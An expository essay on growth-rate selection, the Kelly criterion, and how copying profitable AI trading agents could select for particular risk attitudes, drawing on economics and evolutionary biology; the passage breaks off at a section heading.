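# Growth-Rate Selection in Markets and the Risk Attitudes of Competing AI Agents

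## Repeated gambles, risk attitudes and three meanings of "reckless"

Growth-rate selection is the process by which agents that gamble repeatedly gain or lose share according to how fast their wealth, or their number of copies, multiplies. Economists study it among investors and biologists among animals, and it can also apply to AI agents. Suppose a firm runs several hundred AI trading agents that differ only in how much risk they take. Every month the firm copies the agents that made money and deletes the ones that lost it. After some years, the surviving agents will have particular attitudes to risk that nobody at the firm chose. They might all share one attitude or differ, and some might be reckless.

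Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a small version of this loop. They ran twenty agents on one language model and gave each its own system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. Agents earned currency by answering arithmetic questions. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the experimenters replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was an altered copy of one from the five most profitable survivors. They argue that this broadly matches how people already work with agents, trying several prompts, dropping those that do badly and copying those that do well. Because the agents placed no bets, the experiment does not answer the question about risk, but it does show that the copying needs only a simple setup.

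### Three averages of one gamble

In *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, Heller and Nehama (2021) study which mixture of risk attitudes makes a population grow fastest. They use a gamble that multiplies an agent's stake by 4 or by 0.25, with equal odds. Whether the gamble is a good one depends on which average is used to evaluate it.

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 2.125. If a thousand agents each stake one dollar on a separate toss, they will end up with about 2,125 dollars in total.

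The geometric mean multiplies the outcomes together, each raised to the power of its probability: 4^0.5 × 0.25^0.5 = 1. It describes an agent that stakes everything every round. One win and one loss, in either order, return that agent to its starting wealth, since 4 × 0.25 = 1. Over a very long run, about half the rounds are wins, so the growth factor per round settles at 1. This long-run growth rate always equals the geometric mean of the per-round factors.

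After ten rounds, the agent's wealth averaged over all possible histories is 2.125^10, or roughly 1,878, times its starting sum. But in the median history, with five wins and five losses, the agent ends with exactly its starting sum. More than half of the average comes from a single history, ten wins in a row, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening and multiplies wealth by more than a million.

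The harmonic mean averages the reciprocals of the outcomes and then takes the reciprocal of the result, which here gives 1 / (0.5/4 + 0.5/0.25) = 0.47. One way to interpret this is through the stake an agent would have needed to finish with one dollar, which is 25 cents if it wins and four dollars if it loses. The average stake is 2.125 dollars, and the reciprocal of 2.125 is 0.47. (The average stake matches the gamble's arithmetic mean only because 4 and 0.25 are reciprocals of each other.) The harmonic mean gives heavy weight to bad outcomes. For any risky gamble, it is below the geometric mean, which is below the arithmetic mean.

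### Utility, certainty equivalent and the coefficient ρ

Economists describe an attitude to risk with a utility function, which assigns a number to each level of wealth. The agent chooses the gamble with the highest average of those numbers. On the orthodox view, as described in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha 2011), the function represents an agent's choices but does not explain them. A trading program can therefore have a utility function without having any feelings about money, as long as its choices are consistent enough for some function to fit them.

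The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that an agent finds as good as the gamble. The agent takes the gamble when this amount is higher than the safe payoff on offer. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* sets out the textbook definitions, which compare the certainty equivalent with the gamble's arithmetic mean. The certainty equivalent is below the mean for a risk-averse agent, equal to it for a risk-neutral agent and above it for a risk-seeking agent.

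A single number can express the strength of the attitude. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, written ρ, measures how strongly an agent avoids risks that are proportional to its wealth. When ρ is the same at every level of wealth, the utility of ending with x is

u(x) = (x^(1−ρ) − 1) / (1 − ρ), or ln x when ρ = 1.

At ρ = 0 the formula is a straight line, so the agent values the gamble at its average factor, 2.125. At ρ = 1, average utility is 0.5 × ln 4 + 0.5 × ln 0.25 = 0, so the agent values the gamble at a sure factor of 1, whose logarithm is zero. At ρ = 2 the formula becomes 1 − 1/x. A win has utility 0.75 and a loss −3, for an average of −1.125, which equals the utility of a sure factor of 0.47. For any outcomes and odds, the agent values a gamble at its arithmetic mean when ρ = 0, its geometric mean when ρ = 1 and its harmonic mean when ρ = 2.

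| ρ | Utility of x | Value placed on the 4-or-0.25 gamble | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (x² − 1)/2 | 2.83 | risk seeking |
| 0 | x − 1 | 2.125, the arithmetic mean | risk neutral |
| 1 | ln x | 1, the geometric mean | risk averse |
| 2 | 1 − 1/x | 0.47, the harmonic mean | more risk averse |

These differences are substantial. If the alternative is a sure gain of 50%, the agent with ρ = 0 gambles and the agent with ρ = 1 takes the sure gain. The agent with ρ = 2 would rather lose half its wealth for certain than take the gamble.

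This family of functions suits gambles that multiply wealth, because an agent with a constant ρ puts the same fraction of its wealth into a given risky asset whether it is rich or poor. An agent's ρ can depend on what x counts. Heller and Nehama apply the formula to numbers of offspring, while traders think in money. Okasha points out that extra food may bring an animal extra offspring at a diminishing rate, so an animal that is risk-neutral about offspring will be cautious about food. The same would hold at the trading firm if it capped the number of copies any one agent could have. With proportional copying, where each agent gains copies in proportion to its return, ρ is the same for money and copies.

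### Independent and shared risk

Two gambles can look identical to every agent that takes them and still affect a population very differently. Okasha compares animals killed by predators with animals killed by a very harsh winter. A predator catches one animal and misses the next, so each faces a separate risk, while a harsh winter may kill the whole population at once. Any single animal's chance of death could be 5% a year in both cases.

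The predator poses an independent risk, which falls on each agent separately. The winter poses a shared risk, which strikes all agents making the same choice at once. Economists call these idiosyncratic and aggregate risk, and biologists often call them demographic and environmental stochasticity. If a thousand agents take the 4-or-0.25 gamble and each tosses its own coin, about half of them win in any round. If a single coin toss decides the result for everyone, they all quadruple their money or they all lose three quarters of it.

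Most real risks lie between these extremes, as Okasha says. The risk that a trading agent loses money because its own order fails to go through is nearly independent. If several hundred agents hold the same share when its price collapses, the risk is shared. Agents that run on the same model and read the same news probably share much of their risk, since they will tend to make the same trades.

### What "reckless" can mean

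Someone who worries that selection will breed reckless agents could mean any of three kinds of behaviour by "reckless", and the answer to the firm's question differs for each.

Over-betting means staking a larger fraction of wealth than the Kelly rule gives, the fraction that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For the 4-or-0.25 gamble, with the rest held as cash, that fraction is one half. An agent with ρ = 0.5 stakes all its wealth, twice the Kelly amount, even though it is risk averse by the textbook definition because it values the gamble at 1.56, less than its arithmetic mean of 2.125. Mistaken beliefs can also lead to over-betting. An agent with ρ = 1 that expects to win six times in ten, when the true figure is five, will stake two thirds of its wealth. Over-betting therefore refers to the size of the stake, whether that comes from a taste for risk or a bad forecast.

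Risk neutrality looks reckless when ruin is possible. A risk-neutral agent takes any gamble whose average payoff exceeds the safe payoff, even one that can leave it with nothing. If it is offered a fair coin toss that either triples its wealth or wipes it out, it stakes everything, because the toss multiplies its wealth by 1.5 on average. It does the same after every win. After ten rounds its expected wealth is about 58 times what it started with, but it has only one chance in 1,024 of having anything left. An agent with ρ of 1 or more would not stake its whole wealth on this toss, because for such an agent the utility of having nothing is minus infinity.

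A risk-neutral agent that can choose the size of its stake will usually over-bet, so risk neutrality and over-betting often occur together. They need not when the choice is all or nothing, as it is for Heller and Nehama's agents, each of which must take either the risky option or the safe one without splitting its stake.

A risk-seeking agent has a stronger taste for risk than a risk-neutral one and takes some gambles whose average payoff is below the safe payoff. Suppose a ticket has a 30% chance of tripling the stake and otherwise pays nothing, so that it returns 0.9 times the stake on average. A risk-neutral agent keeps its money, but an agent with ρ = −1 values the ticket at 1.64 times the stake and buys it.

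An argument about one kind of behaviour therefore does not carry over to the others. A proof that selection removes agents who buy tickets that lose money on average would not show whether it also removes risk-neutral agents, who never buy such tickets.

In everyday speech, people also call an agent reckless after the fact, because it took a chance and lost. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) observes that firms which depart from the usual rules and succeed "become" innovators, while those that fail "become" reckless. Used this way, the word describes the outcome, so we cannot infer the agent's attitude to risk from it.

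### Conditions for selection, and Alchian's argument

The biologist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduces natural selection to three conditions: individuals must vary, the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring must resemble each other in how well they survive and reproduce. Lewontin required no particular mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes. He also did not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster than the other.

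The trading firm meets all three conditions if its agents differ in risk attitude, copies keep their parent's attitude at least roughly, and the firm copies some agents more than others. The type is whatever passes from parent to offspring, which could be a gene, an investment rule, a system prompt or a set of model weights. An agent that quadrupled its money on a coin toss passes on its willingness to take such bets but not its luck, so its copies face the same odds it did.

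Agents keep facing choices that their ancestors never faced, so it makes sense to treat what they inherit as an attitude rather than a list of fixed moves. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives this as the reason utility functions might have evolved in animals. He compares them to the chess program Deep Blue, which could not search to the end of a game and so had to score the positions it could reach. A utility function, like a scoring rule of this kind, still gives an answer when the choice is new.

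Alchian had applied selection to business twenty years before Lewontin's paper. He began by arguing that "maximise profit" is a meaningless instruction under uncertainty. Suppose one action has a higher average profit but a wide spread of outcomes, and another has a lower average and a narrow spread. Neither is sure to earn more, so Alchian called it nonsensical to ask which one maximises profit. A firm can still prefer one distribution of profits to the other, and that preference reflects its attitude to risk.

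Alchian argued that survival depends on the profit actually made, whatever the motives or reasoning behind it: "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." He asks the reader to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road that is can predict who will still be travelling later, although no traveller planned anything. He compared imitation in business to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection. The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues closely fits this account, since they never told their agents how the market paid.

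Alchian also wrote that the more uncertain the world, the greater the chance that profits go to the "venturesome and lucky" instead of the careful. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A long run of success is therefore no evidence of skill until one knows how many started and how large and frequent their bets were, and this applies equally to the record of the firm's best agent.

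Later economists drew a bolder conclusion from the same idea. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, recount how Milton Friedman used natural selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit, and how Stephen Enke argued that active competition would eventually leave only firms at or near the optimum. Alchian made the weaker and more defensible claim that survivors only have to be better than their actual rivals, so they can still be far from the optimum. Blume and Easley add that selection can work only on behaviour that is already present. If every agent the firm starts with has a ρ between 0 and 0.5, and copying never changes it, no agent with logarithmic utility will ever appear, however well one would have done.

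## Why compounding wealth favours one size of bet

In the simplest contest, a few agents, one of each type, bet repeatedly on the same favourable gamble. Each can stake any fraction of its wealth, and the odds stay fixed however much the agents bet. (A later section covers odds that the bettors set.) Wealth compounds because each stake is a fraction of the agent's wealth after the previous round. Wealth then grows faster at one size of stake than at any other.

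Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) calculates this stake for a gambler who gets baseball results over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking even-money bets. If the wire is always accurate, the gambler should bet everything and will double his money each time. If the wire is noisy, he has to decide how much to risk on a tip that may be wrong.

Let p be the chance of winning, q = 1 − p the chance of losing, and f the fraction staked. At even money, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n rounds with W wins and L losses, wealth has grown by a factor of (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L, whatever order they came in. The logarithm of that factor, divided by n, is the log growth per round:

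(W/n) ln(1 + f) + (L/n) ln(1 − f)

By the law of large numbers, the share of wins W/n settles at p and the share of losses at q. Log growth therefore settles at

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f),

which is the expected logarithm of one round's growth factor. The slope of this curve is p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f), and it reaches zero at f = p − q. For an even-money bet won with probability 0.6, the Kelly stake is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20% of wealth.

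The logarithm appears because it turns a product of factors into a sum, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. Kelly stated explicitly that the derivation does not depend on how the gambler values money. He also found the link with information theory that he was looking for. At a 20% stake, g is 0.0201, or 0.029 with base-two logarithms, which equals the number of bits of information that a tip of this quality carries about each result.

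The formula extends to other odds. Thorp's *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006) gives the fraction of wealth to stake as (pb − qa)/(ab) for a bet that gains b or loses a per dollar staked. The gamble that multiplies a stake by 4 or 0.25 has b = 3 and a = 0.75, so the Kelly stake is half of wealth, as used earlier.

Kelly found that when several bets are offered at once, the rule sometimes includes one that loses money on average. Suppose a race has three horses with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that tickets on the first two triple the stake if they win. The second ticket returns 0.9 times its price on average, so on its own it would appeal only to a risk-seeking agent. The Kelly bettor still puts 10% of its wealth on the second horse, along with 30% on the first, because the second ticket pays off in some of the cases where the first one fails.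 So we cannot tell from one such purchase that an agent is risk seeking without knowing what else it holds.

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who stake a fixed fraction, and he left open whether another scheme, such as raising the stake after a loss, could do better. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Breiman proved that no scheme can do better in the long run than maximising expected log wealth each round. Unless a rival's strategy comes to resemble the log-maximising one, the ratio of the rival's wealth to the log-maximising bettor's goes to zero with probability one. Breiman also showed that the log-maximising bettor has the shortest expected time to reach a very large wealth target.

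### Four agents and one bet

Now suppose four agents with different values of ρ face the 0.6 bet, and all of them know the odds. An agent with coefficient ρ gets the highest average utility by choosing f so that

(1 + f)/(1 − f) = (p/q)^(1/ρ).

Here p/q is 1.5. For the agent with ρ = 1, the right side is 1.5, so it stakes 20%. The right side is the square root of 1.5 when ρ = 2, and 1.5 squared when ρ = 0.5. The risk-neutral agent stakes everything, since each extra dollar staked earns 20 cents on average.

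| ρ | Stake | Log growth per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds, from $1 | Mean wealth after 100 rounds, from $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.1% | 0.015 | $4.55 | $7.39 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.020 | $7.49 | $50.50 |
| 0.5 | 38.5% | 0.001 | $1.11 | about $1,650 |
| 0 | 100% | minus infinity | $0 | about $83 million |

The wealth of the agent with ρ = 0.5 barely grows, even though the coin is strongly in its favour. Large stakes slow growth because recovering from a loss takes a larger percentage gain. After a 38.5% loss, an agent needs a 62.5% gain to get back to where it was.

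Thorp shows that every favourable bet of this kind has a critical fraction above which wealth tends to zero. For the 0.6 coin that fraction is about 39%. Any agent with ρ below roughly 0.49 stakes more than that, so it ends up with almost nothing even if it never bets all its wealth.

The cautious agent is better off than one that overbets. Ziemba and MacLean point out in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* that staking less than the Kelly amount increases safety but reduces growth, while staking more reduces both.

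If the four agents start with equal wealth, the Kelly bettor's share of the total tends to 100%. The typical ratio of its wealth to that of the agent with ρ = 2 passes 100 to 1 after about 920 rounds. For the agent with ρ = 0.5, this takes about 240 rounds. The risk-neutral agent loses all its wealth the first time it loses a bet. Selection among lone bettors therefore leaves only one size of bet, and if all the bettors know the odds, only one risk attitude.

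### The all-in bettor's average

The agents rank in a different order in the last column of the table. Betting everything gives the highest average wealth of any strategy, because the average grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, the most any stake can achieve. After n rounds the average is 1.2^n times the starting sum.

If the game were run a million times for 20 rounds, starting with one dollar each time, the all-in bettor would still have money in about 37 runs, with a little over $1 million in each. Those few runs raise the all-in bettor's average over all million runs to about $38, compared with $2.19 for the Kelly bettor. After 40 rounds, the all-in average would be about $1,470, but the chance of having any money left in a given run would be less than one in 700 million. A lone bettor gets the result of only one run, while a type with many copies, each tossing its own coin, can come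 much closer to earning the average.

The all-in bettor's problem also depends on compounding. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife gives him one dollar a week to bet and doesn't let him reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average payoff, and with probability one he will get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. His gains add up instead of multiplying, so the law of large numbers applies directly to his dollar winnings. A trading firm could create the same situation by giving each agent a fresh $1,000 every month and keeping the profits in a separate account. An agent that staked everything on the 0.6 bet would then make an average of $200 a month, and one that staked 20% would make $40.

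### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics but denied that it tells anyone how to bet. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), he concedes that someone who maximises average log wealth will almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". He did not see this as a reason to change his tastes. An almost certain lead can come with a small chance of doing very badly, and how much that chance matters depends on the person.

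The agent with ρ = 2 illustrates his point. Its utility depends on the average of 1/x, where x is the factor by which wealth grows. At the Kelly stake, that average for one round is 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1, the same as if the agent kept its money in cash. It is still 1 after a thousand rounds. The agent is therefore indifferent between a thousand rounds of Kelly betting and not betting at all, even though the median result of the betting is more than 500 million times its starting wealth. It would much prefer to stake 10%, and adding more rounds does not move its preferred stake any closer to Kelly's.

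In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) explain why agents with different risk attitudes can still bet differently over a long horizon. Over many rounds the share of wins will almost certainly be close to 60%, but expected utility can still depend mostly on the rare histories in which it is not. Histories with unusually few wins matter most to an agent with ρ above 1, because they would leave it so badly off, while histories with unusually many wins matter most to an agent with ρ below 1. Eden and colleagues prove that, over long horizons, each such agent bets like a Kelly bettor with a distorted belief about the odds. In our example, the agent with ρ = 2 stakes what a Kelly bettor would if it thought the chance of winning was 55%. The corresponding belief is 69% for ρ = 0.5 and 100% for the risk-neutral agent.

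As advice to a person, I think — no reply to Samuelson is needed or available, because his point is correct.

Selection, however, works regardless of why agents choose their bets. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, quotes the economist Harry Markowitz's point that one portfolio can do better than another in the long run without any particular investor having a reason to choose it. Like the travellers in Alchian's example, the agents that end up with nearly all the wealth are those that happened to stake about the right amount. The agent with ρ = 2 can be perfectly rational and still have its share of wealth shrink towards zero.

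A school of thought called ergodicity economics would do without utility functions. One of its founding papers, *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, argues that when Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in the eighteenth century, he inadvertently replaced an average over many gamblers with the growth of one gambler's wealth over time. On this view people maximise growth over time, so they should act as if they had logarithmic utility when gains compound and be risk neutral when gains add up. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* describes an experiment in which subjects' choices shifted in roughly this way between the two kinds of bet. The result is hard to interpret because the subjects presumably had money outside the laboratory, and someone maximising the growth of their whole wealth would be close to risk neutral about small stakes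 in both conditions. Samuelson's objection still applies if the theory is meant as advice. Both sides agree on which stake grows fastest, and the argument about selection relies only on that.

### Errors in the estimated odds

So far every agent has known that the coin wins 60% of the time. Suppose instead that they all believe this but the true figure is 55%. The Kelly stake is then 10%, and the agent with ρ = 1 is staking twice that. Its log growth is about −0.0001 a round, so its wealth slowly shrinks even though the coin favours it. The agent with ρ = 2 stakes 10.1% and grows at almost the best possible rate, 0.005 a round, so selection would favour this more cautious agent.

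An agent unsure of its edge has reason to use "fractional Kelly", which means staking a set fraction of the amount the Kelly formula gives. Thorp's approximation for small edges is that staking c times the Kelly amount yields c(2 − c) times the maximum log growth, so half the Kelly stake keeps three quarters of the growth and double the Kelly stake keeps none. An agent that halves its stake as a precaution therefore gives up a quarter of its growth if its estimate was right. If its edge was only half what it estimated, halving the stake keeps it from betting double the correct Kelly amount and not growing at all.

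Uncertainty by itself does not justify a smaller stake. For any given stake, expected log growth is linear in the chance of winning, so an agent that thinks 55% and 65% equally likely should stake 20% of its wealth on an even-money bet, the same as if it were certain of 60%. The argument for staking less depends on estimates being too high more often than too low, and Thorp gives several reasons to expect this in markets. An unusually good record tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. A pattern found by searching through old data may be partly a coincidence, and a method that works attracts other people's money until the advantage shrinks.

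Caution also helps if an agent cannot continue once its wealth falls below some floor. By Thorp's approximation, a Kelly bettor has a one in two chance of falling to half its starting wealth at some point, and a half-Kelly bettor has a one in eight chance. If a firm deleted every agent that lost half its starting capital, it would eventually delete about half of its Kelly bettors, including those that would later have made fortunes.

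Selection acts on the stakes agents choose, so it cannot separate their attitudes to risk from their forecasts. An agent with ρ = 2 that wrongly believes the chance of winning is 69% will stake 20% on the 0.6 coin and do as well as a log-utility agent that knows the odds. Finding that the survivors stake the Kelly amount would therefore not show that they have logarithmic utility.

### How slowly nearby stakes separate

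Over short periods the Kelly bettor is often behind. After one round of the 0.6 bet, any agent that staked more is ahead of the Kelly bettor with probability 0.6. After two rounds, any agent that staked less is ahead of the Kelly bettor with probability 0.64, because the larger stake comes out ahead only if both rounds are wins.

Thorp calculates how long a Kelly bettor needs to take a reliable lead, using a coin bet that wins 51% of the time, for which the Kelly stake is 2%. After 10,000 tosses, the bettor's expected lead in log wealth over an agent staking 1% is only half a standard deviation. After 160,000 tosses, it is two standard deviations, which corresponds to about a 98% chance of being ahead. Agents staking 1% and 3% are almost impossible to tell apart even after a million tosses, because their stakes are equally far from the best one and their wealth grows at nearly the same rate.

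These figures assume that both agents bet on the same tosses, so much of their luck cancels out. If each has its own coin, the comparison between 1% and 2% takes five times as long. For the 0.6 bet, Thorp's method shows that the Kelly bettor needs about 400 shared tosses to have an 84% chance of leading the agent with ρ = 2, and about 2,000 if the tosses are separate. At one bet a month, that takes about 33 years with shared tosses and 165 years with separate ones. The all-in bettor has a 92% chance of being broke within five months.

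Luck can also affect results over hundreds of bets, even when the bettor has a large advantage. Ziemba reports a simulation of 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14%, repeated 1,000 times from a starting sum of $1,000. Full Kelly betting finished with more than $100,000 in 166 runs and with less than the starting sum in about 130. Its worst result was $18. Half-Kelly betting passed $100,000 only once, but it lost money in fewer than 50 runs, and its worst result was $145. Thorp thinks the Kelly rule is still worth considering even though its advantage can take many bets to show. He compares it to choosing between games with edges of 1.0% and 1.1%. It would take about two million bets to be 84% sure of seeing the difference, but the second game is still the better choice.

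## Independent risks, shared risks and the preferences that evolve

A type with a thousand copies can grow faster than a lone bettor if its copies win and lose separately. When each copy tosses its own coin, the type as a whole can earn close to the all-in bettor's average gain of 20% a round. The extra copies make no difference to growth if one coin decides the result for all of them.

### Two growth rates from one gamble

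Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, derive the cases of independent and shared risk. Suppose each member of a type leaves x offspring with probability m(x) and then dies, and the offspring face the same probabilities.

When the risk is independent, outcomes in a large population occur in roughly the proportions m(x) in each generation. The average number of offspring per member is therefore close to the arithmetic mean, Σ m(x)·x, and the population multiplies by about that number.

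When the risk is shared, all members leave the same number of offspring in a given generation, so the population compounds like a lone bettor's wealth. Its log growth per generation converges to Σ m(x) ln x, the logarithm of the geometric mean. The law of large numbers averages independent risks within each generation, before the outcomes multiply, but it can average shared risks only over many generations.

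Lewontin and Cohen (1969) showed in *On population growth in a randomly varying environment* that the expected size of a population can grow without limit while its chance of extinction approaches one. Suppose a population of 1,000 multiplies by 1.7 in good years and by 0.5 in bad ones, with equal odds. The arithmetic mean of these multipliers is 1.1, so the expected size after a century is nearly 14 million. But because their geometric mean is 0.92, the median size by then is less than one individual.

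A type with a higher long-run growth rate than its rivals eventually makes up almost the whole population. *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) surveys the research that derives preferences from this principle. Okasha explains the handicap of shared risk in another way, by comparing a safe type, whose members always leave 5 offspring each, with a risky type, whose members all leave 9 or all leave 1, with equal odds. If the two types start out equally common, they have the same expected numbers at every date, but the safe type's expected share after one generation is about 60%. The risky type's growth in a good year also enlarges the total population, so its share rises by less than it falls in a bad year.

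### The attitude to risk that selection favours

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, worked out what this implies for an agent's preferences. His model allows a population to start small and die out through bad luck. Among populations that survive, independent risk favours the type with the most expected offspring. When there are shared risks as well, Robson gives the growth rate as

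Σ π_s ln(average offspring in state s).

Here π_s is the probability of a shared state s, such as a hard winter or a market crash, and the average covers all the independent risks that members face in that state. Selection therefore favours risk neutrality towards independent risks to offspring and logarithmic caution towards shared ones. (When agents face choices between the two kinds of risk, a population with a spread of attitudes can grow faster still, as Heller and Nehama show.)

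An agent with these preferences cares about what happens to everyone else. It values the 4-or-0.25 gamble as much as a sure factor of 2.125 if each agent tosses its own coin, but only as much as a sure factor of 1 if all agents share one coin. It may choose lower prizes at the same odds. Suppose the separate coins pay 3.9 or 0.24, while the shared coin still pays 4 or 0.25. The separate coins are worse for the individual whether it wins or loses, yet the type grows by a factor of 2.07 with separate coins and does not grow with the shared coin. Robson notes that such preferences violate expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

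The violations extend to how agents revise their plans. Sadowski and Sarver (2026), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences*, use a more general version of Robson's model to study choices agents make after some of the uncertainty is resolved. They find that the best type keeps to the plan it would have made beforehand, which sometimes means taking account of outcomes that can no longer happen.

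Diminishing returns are another source of risk aversion. Suppose the number of offspring is proportional to food^β, where β lies between 0 and 1. The favoured type then has ρ = 1 − β for independent risks to food. For shared risks it has ρ = 1 whatever β is, because the logarithm of food^β is β times the logarithm of food. If offspring rise with the square root of food, for example, ρ is 0.5 for independent risks and 1 for shared risks. Robson and Samuelson show more generally that the favoured type is always more averse to shared risk than to independent risk.

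Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *The origin of risk aversion*, find the same split in a model where individuals choose between two actions. They argue that the result is basic enough to hold across species regardless of physiology or genes, which is a reason to expect it in trading programs too. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* explains the independent case by diversification. Individuals in separate niches already spread the population's risk, so they can all make the same individually best choice without endangering the type.

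Samuelson's objection that the Kelly rule may not suit a person's tastes is weaker in biology, where selection acts on the tastes themselves, so there is no prior taste to respect. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* makes this comparison and says the case for the geometric mean is considerably stronger for populations than for investors.

### A thousand copies of one bettor

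The 0.6 even-money bet shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a type has 1,000 copies with $1 each, and each copy bets on its own coin. After each round, the firm pools their money and divides it equally among the next round's 1,000 copies.

If every copy stakes everything, about 600 of them double their dollar and 400 lose it, so the pool grows to about $1,200. If every copy stakes 20%, the winners have $1.20 and the losers 80 cents, and the pool grows to about $1,040. Each extra dollar staked adds 20 cents to the pool on average, so staking everything is best for the pool. After 20 rounds, the all-in copies have about $38,000 between them, and the Kelly copies, which stake 20%, have about $2,200.

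The chance that all 1,000 copies lose in the same round is about 1 in 10^398. With only ten copies, the chance is about 1 in 9,500 each round, so a type with few copies has a reason not to risk everything.

Now suppose one coin flip per round decides the result for every copy. The first loss, which comes on average in the third round or sooner, wipes out all the all-in copies and leaves them nothing to pool. The Kelly copies grow at 2.0% a round, no faster than a lone Kelly bettor.

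Partly shared risks fall between independent and fully shared ones. Suppose nine in ten of the type's coins win in half of all rounds, and three in ten win in the other half. No copy knows in advance which kind of round it is in, so each still has a 60% chance of winning. Robson's formula gives a best stake of 62.5%, which makes the pool grow by 6.1% a round.

| How the copies' luck is related | Growth per round, staking 20% | Growth per round, staking everything |
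|---|---|---|
| Separate coins | 4.0% | 20% |
| Good and bad rounds, as above | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| One coin for all | 2.0% | total loss at the first losing toss |

In every row the best stake is the one that maximises the expected logarithm of the pool. The Kelly rule still holds, but it applies to the type's combined wealth. A copy that stakes everything on its own coin is over-betting by the standard of a lone bettor, while the pool it belongs to is not. This makes it hard to judge an agent's stake without knowing how its luck is related to that of its copies. (How far copies of one AI model share their risks is an empirical matter for a later section.)

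Tickets that lose money on average are a bad buy even when the risks are independent. If each of the 1,000 copies spends its dollar on the ticket with a 30% chance of tripling the stake, the pool shrinks by about 10% a round. So the result favours a type that is reckless in the sense of being risk neutral, and penalises a risk-seeking one.

Okasha reports a result by the biologist John McNamara that describes caution about shared risk as a distortion of the odds. The favoured type acts as if it were maximizing average growth, but with each shared state's probability divided by the whole population's growth factor in that state. Suppose everyone stakes 20% of their wealth on the shared 0.6 coin. The weight on winning is 0.6/1.2 and the weight on losing is 0.4/0.8, so both are 0.5. The coin then looks fair, and staking more or less would not raise the weighted average. Losses get extra weight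 because a dollar is a larger share of total wealth when everyone else has lost money too.

### The need for fresh division

The outcome for the all-in copies also depends on how the pool is divided. Suppose each of the 1,000 copies has its own coin but keeps its own winnings and stakes them all again each round. After n rounds, the expected number of copies with any money is 1,000 × 0.6^n, or 1.3 after 13 rounds and 0.8 after 14. After 20 rounds, there is a 96% chance that all of them are broke. In the other 4% of cases, nearly always just one copy still has money, a little over $1 million.

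Without pooling, the expected total after 20 rounds is still about $38,000, the same as with pooling. But the type almost certainly ends up with nothing, whereas pooling would almost certainly leave it with something near that sum. As the rounds go by, fewer and fewer copies hold all the money, until a single flip can lose everything the type has, even though each copy flips its own coin.

Pooling less often can be enough if the type has many copies. If the firm divides the money every five rounds, about 78 of the 1,000 copies will have $32 each by then, and the type grows almost as reliably as before. With ten rounds between divisions, about six copies will have $1,024 each, and the chance that every copy has lost everything is roughly 1 in 430. With twenty rounds, every copy will probably have lost everything before the first division.

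A firm can get the same protection without pooling if it turns winnings into new copies. Suppose it replaces an agent that has doubled its dollar with two agents that have a dollar each and toss their own coins. This proportional copying closely resembles the way animals reproduce in Robson's model, where each offspring faces its own risks. An all-in agent leaves two copies with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4, so a line that starts from one agent has a two in three chance of eventually dying out. With ten founders, the chance that every line dies out is 1.7%, and with 1,000 it is negligible. The all-in type then grows at 20% a round, as long as the firm lets the number of agents grow with its money.

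The effect of independent risk on fitness depends on the size of the population. Okasha gives two approximations by the biologist John Gillespie, in which fitness is average output minus a penalty for its variance. The penalty is half the variance when risk is shared, and the variance divided by the number of individuals when risk is independent. For a 20% stake on the coin that wins with probability 0.6, the average factor is 1.04 and the variance is 0.0384. With shared risk, fitness is therefore about 1.0208, close to the true geometric mean of 1.0203. With independent risk in a population of 1,000, the penalty is only about 0.00004.

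Real selection can differ from the large-population results in other ways. Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, simulated competition between two simple strategies. They found that population size, the number of decisions in a lifetime and how one generation produces the next could all substantially affect the outcome. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* reports that simulated populations of limited size tended towards risky preferences when more types were competing.

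### Growth rates, disasters and age

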